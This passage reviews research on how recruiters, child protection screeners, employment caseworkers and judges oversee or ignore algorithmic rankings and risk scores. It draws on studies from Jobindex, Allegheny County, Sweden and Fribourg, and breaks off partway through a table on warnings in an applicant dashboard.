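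Individual recruiters seem to have made little difference to the ratio, since only 2.7% of its variation was between recruiters. There is no sign of an especially watchful group whose shortlists were consistently more balanced. This is weak evidence about distrust, because the researchers did not measure the recruiters' attitudes. Chance also causes much of the variation between jobs, with only about 23 people contacted for each.

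Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, but it does know how people responded to its messages. Of the 1.35 million contacts, 14.9% led to a positive response, 13.7% to a negative one and the rest to none. Jobs with a more equal gender balance had very slightly more positive responses (a correlation of 0.067). Contacting more women therefore does not seem to have led to fewer positive responses. The responses do not show that recruiters chose better candidates, though, because someone can be interested in a job without being suitable for it.

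Other companies have used similar measures. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) recommends judging a ranking by how likely a candidate is to receive a message from a recruiter and answer it positively, because both sides have to be interested. The drawback for measuring oversight is that if recruiters contact the top names out of habit and some reply, the ranking looks good even when better candidates further down never heard about the job.

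*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) describes how to test a ranking for bias when the auditor cannot see all the information behind it. The auditor needs to know each candidate's group and outcome, such as how well they would have done in the job. Jobindex does not have this outcome for anyone, whether or not it contacted them.

The researchers also have a stake in the recommender they evaluated, since they developed it. ITU's *AI driven job matching has a bias problem*, a 2024 news article, announced that Kaya would divide his time between Jobindex and the university. Of the two researchers, only he had access to the data. A replication by outsiders would be valuable, although the arrangement does not make the results wrong and the paper reports enough detail for readers to question its conclusions.

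### Field experiments with recommendations

Comparable evidence from other workplaces is scarce. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports an experiment in an online labour market that recommended workers to some employers but not others. Employers who received recommendations filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than those who did not. The experiment found no evidence that they hired fewer workers from outside the recommendations.

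Unlike the Jobindex study, this experiment had a control group and hiring data. It suggests that a recommender can add candidates without replacing an employer's own search, especially when few people are likely to apply. But the participants were employers filling their own vacancies, who may know more about the job than an agency recruiter and have no daily quota. The experiment also tested whether recommendations help fill jobs, not whether employers notice bad ones.

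*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment with reviewers in selective college admissions, also says that research in real institutions is limited. Its design could be useful for recruiting. The researchers varied which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs was shown for the same reviewer and application. This let them measure how much the input changed the decision without knowing which decision was right.

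Researchers could apply the same approach at Jobindex by building two rankings that are equally good on past data but order the candidates differently, and showing one or the other at random. If sceptical recruiters contacted different people depending on which ranking they saw, the order would be influencing them despite their scepticism, and researchers could detect this without knowing who was best for the job.

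### What clicks leave out

Logs record behaviour as it happens, can cover tens of thousands of jobs, and can reveal patterns that no single recruiter would notice. *From Queries to Candidates* (2025), an analysis of nearly 18,000 search tasks at a large Scandinavian recruitment agency, found that recruiters spent more time on each query as a session went on. Few people would remember this accurately if asked later.

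The logs do not record why recruiters use or skip the recommender's list. If a recruiter skips it because it failed her last week, the log entry is the same as if she skips it because her manager is waiting. The logs may also count a CV as viewed once its summary appears on her screen, whether or not she reads it.

Bogers and Kaya watched recruiters at work partly because people in surveys and interviews may not remember what they did, and because experienced staff find it hard to describe knowledge they use without thinking. The five recruiters may have searched more carefully than usual because they knew someone was watching. Observation can still explain a decision that looks arbitrary in the data. If the payroll recruiter skips the list and types in the name of a former employer, the log will record the search and the message that followed, but not the phone call that made her think of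 it.

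## Case records from public services that use risk scores

A call screener at a child protection hotline has to make a decision on every report, and the risk score appears next to a case she is already working on. In the position-based model, her chance of reading the file is 1 whatever the score, so the software can't cause her to miss a family the way a ranked list can cause a reader to miss the woman at position 64.

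Distrust may do little good in recruiting because sceptics never open the files that would confirm their doubts. If so, it should protect decisions better where professionals open every file anyway. Case records from public services help to test this hypothesis. If it holds, caseworkers should depart from the software mainly when it is wrong, and the people concerned should be better off. The records contain little information about how much the caseworkers distrusted the software, so they test more directly whether independent checking works than whether distrust causes it.

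### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the tool uses public records to predict whether each child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest score of any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation. The screener can still close the case if a supervisor agrees.

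Some of the early scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for families that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault offered a rare chance to see how screeners responded to wrong scores, since it would have been unethical to show them such scores for real families on purpose.

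| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners dealt well with scores that were too low. They sent about the same share of cases that should have had the mandatory label for investigation, however low the displayed score was. The families they chose also tended to need help. When investigators visited families whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, they accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

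Screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate cases wrongly labelled mandatory, but they still investigated 57% of them. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

These results don't prove that screeners noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated many of the underestimated cases, because she could see the family's history in the county's database and hear about the current problem from the caller. But the tool did influence the screeners as a group. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, while the share they investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Their own information limited the damage when the tool was wrong.

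De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still see the original records and had learned the job without a score. They don't know whether screeners hired later would do as well. This fault was also easier to catch than some others because the records contradicted the score. If the model had learned a misleading pattern from accurate records, nothing in the database would have warned screeners. Most of the errors were also small, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later version of the study, calls the scores "misestimated" instead of "erroneous".

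The screeners' success doesn't show that they distrusted the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener can trust a score as a measure of risk and still decide against an investigation, for example because coworkers have recently completed one.

### What caseworkers said about surprising scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to find out how caseworkers discuss a score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and decided together whether to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether authorities would remove the child from the home within two years. Teams with access opened the score only after discussing the case and reaching a first view.

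The transcripts cover 207 reports, some without a score. When a score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers said something like "sounds about right" and went on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score. The team could have used this to interpret a 12, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

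When a score conflicted with their view, caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that the score would be 8, but it was 15. After hearing that the family's history was not too bad, the caseworker kept 8. Others argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to alcohol, or that it had too little information about the family's circumstances.

Some of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so a child's recent injury could not raise the score. But caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise it, and the tool did not use those either. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. A caseworker who misunderstands what goes into a score can easily dismiss a useful one, or accept a bad one because it fits her idea of how the tool works.

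Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards more scrutiny. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered the ambiguous evidence after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led them to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family about an allegation of sexual abuse.

The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The transcripts are better evidence of that. Scores and decisions could be closely related even if nobody looked at the scores, because both depend partly on the family's history. In a small sample, they could also appear unrelated even if the scores had some influence.

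Eiermann and colleagues found that these caseworkers doubted particular scores, but found no resistance to the software in principle. The transcripts cannot show whether the doubts were justified, because nobody established which scores were wrong. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

### Departures from the Swedish recommendations

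Researchers can use Swedish employment records to follow jobseekers after a caseworker has departed from the software's recommendation. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker will find work without help within six months. The caseworker doesn't see the score, only a recommendation of independent search, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as training. The score cut-offs for each recommendation vary with how long the person has been unemployed. The caseworker then interviews the jobseeker, and can correct the information and run the software again before deciding.

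The service makes some departures from the recommendation harder than others. In 2022, a caseworker needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance against the recommendation. The service strongly advised against withholding recommended assistance and required her to record a reason if she did. She could make other departures freely.

In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022, grouping the options into independent search and some kind of programme. Caseworkers departed from 9.3% of recommendations for independent search and 53.7% of recommendations for a programme. The overall rate was only 13.5% because about nine in ten recommendations were for independent search.

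Some of these departures may not have been deliberate. The data contain no direct record of most decisions, so Rambjer usually inferred them from whether the person started a programme within three months. A jobseeker who should have started intensive support but had to wait more than three months would be counted as a departure.

Jobseekers book a time without knowing which caseworker they will get, so caseworkers see similar mixes of people. Rambjer could therefore estimate how departures from the software affected employment by comparing jobseekers whose caseworkers often departed from it with those whose caseworkers rarely did. The average departure rate reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with no departures. The estimate for 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant, but it covered fewer than half as many jobseekers. Earnings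 were about 3% lower over both periods.

Rambjer also asked whether caseworkers left the right people to search on their own. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe how someone in a programme would have done without it, but the almost random allocation of jobseekers allows an estimate. Suppose that 58% of people find work when caseworkers leave 80% of jobseekers to search alone, and 57% do when caseworkers leave 90%. Extending that trend gives an estimate of 56% if everyone searched alone. Rambjer repeated this for jobseekers above different scores to estimate how the software's choices would have turned out.

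With the same share of people left to search for work alone, those chosen by caseworkers had an employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than those the software would have chosen. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the software, but caseworkers on average did about half a percentage point better than random selection.

The software was not very accurate. According to the service, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The service replaced it with an updated version in April 2023. Caseworkers who doubted the software had good reason to, but on average their departures from its scores did not make up for its weaknesses.

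The caseworkers' recorded reasons help to explain this. The table covers people whom caseworkers left to search alone even though the software recommended job search assistance. It compares their employment rate with the 55.6% that Rambjer estimates for random selection.

| Reason for the departure | Jobseekers | Difference from random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
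| Caseworker expected them to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |
| All departures of this kind | 6,607 | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Caseworkers did best when they had learned a fact the software lacked, such as the start date of a new job. Their own predictions were also better than chance, though by much less. People who declined a programme did far worse, but this doesn't prove that a programme would have helped them. A caseworker may also have wanted to respect their wishes. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction alone can't explain the caseworkers' results, and that the caseworkers were probably also pursuing other aims.

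Caseworkers may have made placements fairer by departing from the software's recommendations. The software recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it to 15.3% and 12.7%, mostly by putting more Swedish-born people in programmes. But their departures also reduced employment among the Swedish-born and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants, so this looks like good oversight only if it is judged by the gap and not by employment.

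The Swedish result may not hold elsewhere. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together* (not the hiring experiment of the same title) describes an experiment covering 4,681 families reported to child protection. Teams could consult a risk score for a random set of these families and remained free to decide whom to investigate. Rambjer cites the experiment as a case in which people and an algorithm achieved better outcomes together.

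### A forecast that changed behaviour more than beliefs

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment from 2013 and 2014 with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After the first meeting, caseworkers estimated how long each person would be unemployed. For a random half of the jobseekers, they then saw the software's prediction, which came without a recommendation.

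Arni and Körtner describe the caseworker's revised belief as a weighted average:

revised belief = λ × her own estimate + (1 − λ) × the software's prediction

A caseworker gives her own estimate a weight λ between 0 and 1, and gives the software's prediction the remaining weight. If her λ is 1, she ignores the software. If she expects 100 days of unemployment, the software predicts 200, and her λ is 0.9, she revises her estimate to 110. The more reliable her own estimates are compared with the software's, the higher her λ should be.

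In Fribourg, a high λ made sense. The software's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. An extra 100 days in the software's prediction corresponded to only about four more days of actual unemployment on average, compared with 33 for an extra 100 days in a caseworker's estimate. The software could still help, because its predictions were too optimistic by 65 days on average, while caseworkers' were too optimistic by 82. In about 60% of cases, its prediction would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction.

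Caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later. Those who had seen a prediction had changed their minds only slightly more than those who had not, mostly about people with a short predicted time out of work. By then, both groups had learned more about the jobseekers, so the researchers may have missed an immediate effect that later faded. Only 1,174 cases had both estimates.

The prediction had a clearer effect on what caseworkers did, but it was the opposite of the canton's aim, which was to give more support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. When the software predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, caseworkers were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These jobseekers also found work sooner. Caseworkers made no clear changes to sanctions, programmes or the number of applications they required.

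Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. A supervisor who sees a prediction that someone will find work quickly may ask why an apparently easy case is taking so long. A general preference for easy cases is a less likely explanation, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. However, Arni and Körtner did not test the fear of blame directly.

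A caseworker may have little faith in a prediction and still act on it because her supervisor can see it. The Fribourg caseworkers found the questionnaire that fed the software cumbersome, and most refused to fill it in until supervisors made it practically compulsory. They objected partly to the extra work, so their refusal doesn't show how much they distrusted the predictions.

### Lawyers and judges who left the software alone

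A professional can also avoid a system's mistakes by not using it. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not evaluate its effect on sentencing.

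In tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the lawyers did. Interviews suggested that habit and doubts about its benefits kept the lawyers from using it. Some also distrusted it because it lacked information they had.

The caseworkers in Douglas County made the same objection, and professionals often do know more. But they may give that knowledge too much weight or use it inconsistently. The defenders would have predicted sentences better with the software, while the Fribourg caseworkers had good reason to prefer their own estimates. In both places, finding this out required comparing the two sets of predictions with actual outcomes.

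Not using a tool, even for good reason, is different from overseeing it. The defenders kept the software's errors away from their clients, but they did not find or correct those errors, and they also missed its correct predictions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar response among judges. It draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, and reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, which they called "useless" and "boring". If a court counted each sentence that differed from the tool's assessment as an override, it would have a high override rate even if no judge had checked the tool.

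### Why an override rate is not enough

In a hypothetical example, three caseworkers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each caseworker overrides 20. Every case has only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one creates a mistake.

| Caseworker | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
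|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Clara | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If they had followed every recommendation, each would have made 20 wrong decisions. Anna makes fewer than half that many. Ben overrides a fifth of the right recommendations and a fifth of the wrong ones, as he would if he chose at random, so he makes more mistakes than the software, and Clara makes the most. All three override 20% of recommendations. This rate reflects how readily they depart from the software, so it is closer to the criterion in signal detection theory than to sensitivity.

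When all mistakes are equally serious, overrides improve decisions only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. If missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary investigation, a caseworker can reasonably investigate many cases that were correctly recommended for closure to catch one that was not. This difference in harm also gives her a reason to be careful about overriding recommendations to investigate.

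Allegheny screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished wrong labels from correct ones to some extent. But most overrides were probably of correct labels. About 40 of every 100 labels would have had to be wrong for half of the 34 overrides to fall on wrong ones, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

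Many of those overrides may have been good decisions. A correctly calculated score can be high for a family that doesn't need an investigation, and of the reports they investigated after the tool's introduction, investigators did not accept 56% for services. An office therefore has to decide what counts as a wrong output before it can judge overrides. A score can be miscalculated, it can be calculated correctly but predict poorly, or it can predict well but be a poor guide to what a family needs.

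Judges' departures from sentencing recommendations are also hard to classify as mistakes or corrections. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessments but systematically departed from the associated recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, and they read the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. It would therefore be misleading to count every departure as either a failed prediction by the judge or a successful correction.

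A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right, that caseworkers don't check it, or that overriding it is too much trouble. Swedish caseworkers needed a committee's approval for some overrides and no approval for others, while Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval only to override the highest scores. Differences in override rates between such systems reflect their rules as much as the people who work under them.

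An office could measure oversight using a random sample of cases, including ones where the caseworker followed the software. Experienced colleagues could review each case without seeing the score or the original decision, and technicians could recalculate the scores from corrected records. The office could then compare how often caseworkers overrode wrong outputs with how often they overrode right ones. It would also need to follow up with people whose cases it closed, since it may not learn that it missed neglect until someone reports the family again.

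## Interviews on why professionals use lists they doubt

Case records can show how often a caseworker followed a score, but seldom why. When researchers ask professionals why they use systems they doubt, many of the answers are about the job rather than the software. A recruiter may distrust a ranking but need somewhere to start, and a caseworker may follow a score she disagrees with because she doesn't want to explain herself to a manager.

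### Too many files and no better place to start

Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and other hiring staff in 2020, most of them in North America. One manager had 41 applicants who had completed an online test. He said the predicted score was the most important result because it gave him an order for reviewing them. He also set a minimum score so his team would not lose the time the software saved. An analyst at another company said staff there rarely looked at candidates in the bottom tier.

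Neither man opposed the software. The manager compared its scores with his own assessments and said a large gap would worry him. But if he assesses only people who score above his minimum, he can find those the software overrated but not those it underrated.

More sceptical recruiters may work in much the same order. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, showed two recruiters in the Netherlands recommended matches, each with an explanation. The recruiters said they would never trust the system blindly and would always want to read the CV and vacancy themselves. But if the explanation made sense, they would "move that CV and vacancy to the top ...".

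These two statements are compatible because the recruiters decided for themselves who was suitable but let the system influence whom they read about first. A recruiter who works this way might eliminate trust bias but still have position bias.

This account of how doubt and reliance coexist is plausible, but it comes from two people describing what they would do. Schellingerhout and colleagues had also picked examples with explanations that looked sensible, and they did not watch anyone fill a vacancy.

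Lack of time came up in public services too. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a 2019 workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. Job centre caseworkers can be responsible for up to 50 people, and some feared that under such pressure they would accept whatever the software suggested. Several recruiters in the think-aloud study by Fabris and colleagues expected busy co-workers to do the same.

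### Mandates, colleagues and a flood of applications

Professionals do not always decide for themselves whether to use a system. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. Most used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to write job descriptions and interview questions or to summarise candidates. Some also used it to filter applicants or score how well they matched a job, so only part of the evidence concerns anything like a ranked list.

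One recruiter's company had set every department a goal of using AI more the following year. Another recruiter said that "the company is asking us to use it". Others had noticed colleagues closing cases faster, or feared that their business would fall behind. Recruiters also believed that AI had made it easier to apply for unsuitable jobs, and they turned to filters to cope with the volume of applications.

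A low opinion of a tool's output does not always make people use it less. One recruiter said that ChatGPT's search queries sometimes did not work, but that she often just tried again later. Another found AI only sometimes helpful, yet used it "all the time".

However, professionals can use a tool without relying on it. A third recruiter in the study still searched for candidates by hand because she thought this gave her the best ones. If the payroll recruiter's manager only wants to see that she has opened the ranked list, she can open it and then search the database instead. A mandate affects whom she contacts only if it also takes away the time or the freedom to look elsewhere.

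The sample probably makes such pressure look more effective than it is. Surati and colleagues invited only people who had used generative AI in hiring, so they could not hear from recruiters who had refused to use it.

### Overrides that somebody counts

The most direct evidence that professionals rely on a tool without trusting it comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. The county had been using its risk score for about five years by then.

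Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool calculated the score. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the information they entered. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again, with no apparent change to the case. A screener compared using it to "religious faith".

Staff also knew that the county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but several felt that in some months they had overridden too many. Some said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. One supervisor described talking screeners through high-scoring cases that raised no safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

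The screener would probably keep relying on the score in this way however her opinion of it changed. She could know that a case didn't need an investigator and still send one.

Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. Supervisors had to write down their reasons for overriding a mandatory investigation. The tool's designers meant this to make staff reflect and to let them report faulty scores, but staff found it tedious. When they reported a problem, they often got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right. Some gave up, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

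Arni and Körtner suspected a similar fear of blame among Swiss caseworkers but did not test it. The Allegheny interviews make their explanation more believable because workers there described this fear themselves. The incentives also favor following a high score. If a supervisor overrides a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the file shows that she rejected a warning. If she follows the score and the family turns out to need nothing, she has little to explain to the analysts.

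The caseworkers who carried out the investigations pushed in the opposite direction, sometimes complaining about the cases they received. They did not see the score, so a supervisor could not easily use it to justify her decision to them. One supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. A screener thought the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if everyone always followed the tool.

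Some workers acted on their doubts while entering a case, instead of overriding the score afterwards. They ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. One worker, who believed that certain allegations raised the score unfairly, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering the case. If a worker lowers a score this way and then follows it, her decision appears in the records as agreement with the tool. She may have corrected an error or hidden a danger, depending on whether she understood the tool, and workers' ideas about it were only partly right. For instance, they thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, but more children lowered it.

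### Recommendations as support for an argument

Professionals may also want a recommendation because it will persuade somebody else. In Danish job centres, medical documentation costs money and a manager has to approve it. The caseworkers in the workshop thought that advice from an AI would strengthen their request. They also imagined telling an unemployed person that an internship had helped most people in the same situation.

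The two Dutch recruiters similarly wanted explanations that gave them points to raise when persuading a candidate and a company to accept a match. They also thought a diagram of the system's reasoning might help them defend a decision to a supervisor.

All of this can happen even if the professional doesn't believe the system. Suppose the payroll recruiter likes the candidates at positions 3 and 64 equally. If the haulage firm asks about them, she can point to a high match score for the higher-ranked candidate, but only to her memory of a phone call for the other. She may choose the higher-ranked candidate because that choice is easier to defend, even if she gives the score no weight herself.

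One Danish caseworker would have liked a reminder that someone had failed to complete nine internships, but he said such advice "should not be archived" because he was still the specialist. Leaving it out of the file would make it easier for him to ignore bad advice, but it would also prevent his office from finding out how often he had ignored good advice.

Flügge and colleagues mostly asked caseworkers about systems they had to imagine. Denmark's employment agency had already introduced a prediction of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers struggled to understand it or see its value. People may find a tool more useful as support before they have had to explain its output to anyone.

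### Confidence in one's own check

People who believe they will catch any mistake have less reason to worry about where a recommendation came from. The recruiters in the American interviews overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

One recruiter's office used AI for a first screening, and she said she did not necessarily have to double-check whom it had filtered out. Another moved the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the software what to do. Both women trusted their tools, so neither was a sceptic who failed to check. But their accounts show that a professional can be responsible for a decision, and feel in charge of it, without checking it.

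Even a sceptical recruiter who carefully compares every candidate with a scoring guide will repeat any mistake in the guide. Surati and colleagues point out that AI often shaped the standards by which recruiters judged candidates. One director's team used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that the seventh item did not belong, and ended up with inappropriate rankings.

Recruiters did become suspicious of applicants, and several distrusted CVs that matched the advertisement too well because they suspected that AI had written them. This suspicion could help when they use a ranked list, since software that compares CVs with advertisements is likely to place such CVs near the top. It could also penalise honest applicants whose CVs happen to match. Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters then fall back on gut feeling and cultural fit, which can introduce other biases.

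Checking also depends on skills that people may lose. A recruiter who used ChatGPT to write technical interview questions said she would know much more if she had studied the technology, and compared herself to someone "reading from a prompter". Another recruiter, with a year's experience, was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. A Danish caseworker compared the danger to losing the ability to find one's way after relying on GPS.

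Lost skill would lower a professional's sensitivity in the signal detection model, and more distrust would not restore it. Neither study tested anyone's skills, so this remains a concern rather than a measured effect. It is relevant to the Allegheny screeners, who may have succeeded with faulty scores partly because they had learned the job without a score. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said they had never done the job without the tool.

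### Professionals who walk away

Some people respond to doubt by ignoring recommendations. *What Do Humanities Scholars Need?* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald, 2026) analyses what 18 participants said about their research in focus groups on a digital archive of medieval charters. One participant said, "I frankly ignore recommender systems", because the reason for a recommendation was rarely relevant to them. This person wanted to know why the system had suggested a document, and would then check the authority behind it.

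Others explained why an accurate recommender might still be unhelpful. Some wanted documents that challenged their current argument, but many recommenders suggest items similar to what a person has already chosen. An archivist called trust and transparency a key value of the profession. However, only one participant is recorded as ignoring recommenders. The archive did not have a recommender, so that remark must be about systems elsewhere.

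Two of the recruiters whom Li and colleagues interviewed avoided parts of hiring software. One, an independent recruiter for technical jobs, stopped using a search tool because he could do the same work himself "with a little bit of time". The other continued to use two large job sites but avoided their AI features by writing her own searches and changing the order of the results. She had often hired people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements and did very well in the job, and she feared that the software would overlook such candidates.

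She also read profiles further down the results, because her broad searches put many poor matches at the top. This is a rare description of distrust leading someone to read more of a list. Nobody checked whether her searches found better people than the software's suggestions. She was finding it harder to work this way because the sites were removing manual search options.

The scholars and these two recruiters had another way to reach the material, and enough time and skill to use it. A historian's project can last for months or years, so a charter missed today may turn up later, but the payroll recruiter has only until the end of the day. Experience matters too. A recruiter six months into the job told Li and colleagues that software had made searching much easier than she had expected. If she came to doubt the software, she might not know how to search without it.

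At Jobindex, where low trust slowed adoption at first, recruiters can skip the list and use a full search engine instead. Kaya and Bogers add that the recruiters have the final responsibility for whom they contact. A recruiter who cannot skip the list mainly lacks time or another way to find candidates. A hotline screener, by contrast, cannot disagree with a score without consequences, because it stays on the case, her supervisor sees it, and she must explain in writing why she overrode a high one.

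### How far to believe the reasons

Interviews are good at revealing constraints that click logs miss, such as the monthly meeting about overrides. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) similarly argues for studying workers inside their agencies, because isolated experiments leave out the organisational pressures, time limits and scarce resources that shape decisions.

Interviews are much worse at revealing the influence of a list's order. A recruiter can report that her manager wants her to use the list, but she cannot see whom she would have contacted if the order had been different. People who do not notice position bias will not give it as a reason. Interviews may therefore exaggerate the importance of targets and managers, because workers are aware of them. Workers are also more comfortable citing pressure from above than their own inattention.

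When professionals say they distrust a ranking, they can also be describing themselves. An archivist who says transparency is a key value and a caseworker who insists he is the specialist are each partly saying what a good member of their profession does. Surati and colleagues suggest something similar about recruiters, who may underestimate AI's part in final decisions because they believe it should not make them.

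Professionals' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the Danish workshop, nine of 23 caseworkers voted to let an algorithm decide whether to request medical documentation, and the other 14 wanted its advice. In later interviews, caseworkers explained that such a request could seem like a sign of distrust and damage their relationship with the unemployed person, so the decision was less simple than the vote suggested and depended on timing and the person involved.

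The best check is to compare what people say with what they do. Kawakami and colleagues watched the Allegheny staff make 21 decisions or recommendations with the tool. This is better than relying on memory, but 21 is too few to estimate how often pressure changed the outcome. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combines interviews at the same office with records of thousands of children reported between August 2016 and May 2018. It compares staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule that would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

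| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rule based on the score alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff using the score | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Staff before the tool's introduction | 53% | 41% | 11 points |

Staff departed from the score often enough to more than halve the gap the rule would have produced. They also closed the cases of 21% of the children the tool had labelled for mandatory investigation. (De-Arteaga and colleagues' higher figure of 34% counts reports rather than children.) The workers were evidently not following every high score out of fear. But the gap had been close to this size before the tool arrived, so they may have been keeping to their earlier practice rather than deliberately correcting the tool.

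The records do not refute what workers said about pressure, because nobody can count the overrides that staff considered and abandoned. The records also end three years before the interviews, which took place in July 2021, and workers said they had come to disagree with the tool less. Override rates from 2018 to 2021 could show whether they remembered correctly.

Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners use the tool with caution, but that their decisions follow the predicted risk more closely than before the tool was introduced. The county takes this as a sign that screeners are using the information effectively. They could also be tired of explaining why they disagree. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask screeners to record a private judgement before they see the score, then find out how the families fared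 in cases where the official decision differed from that judgement.

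## Tests of changes to the list, the instructions and the workflow

An employer can try to improve checking without changing what its staff think of the software. Some changes could make staff read more files, while others could help them better judge the files they read. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, reading 30 more files helped more than judging the first 30 perfectly. Researchers have mostly tested changes that could improve judgement.

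### Warnings about errors and responsibility

A written warning is easy to add and could get people to read more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one with the applicant dashboard described earlier. Its 93 participants, mostly students, appear to be the same people whose search strategies Malin and colleagues analysed later, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Kupfer and colleagues included participants who had opened no details, and counted how many of the five best applicants each person selected.

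The table compares the three sets of instructions described earlier.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Best applicants selected (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Best applicants selected (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
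| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

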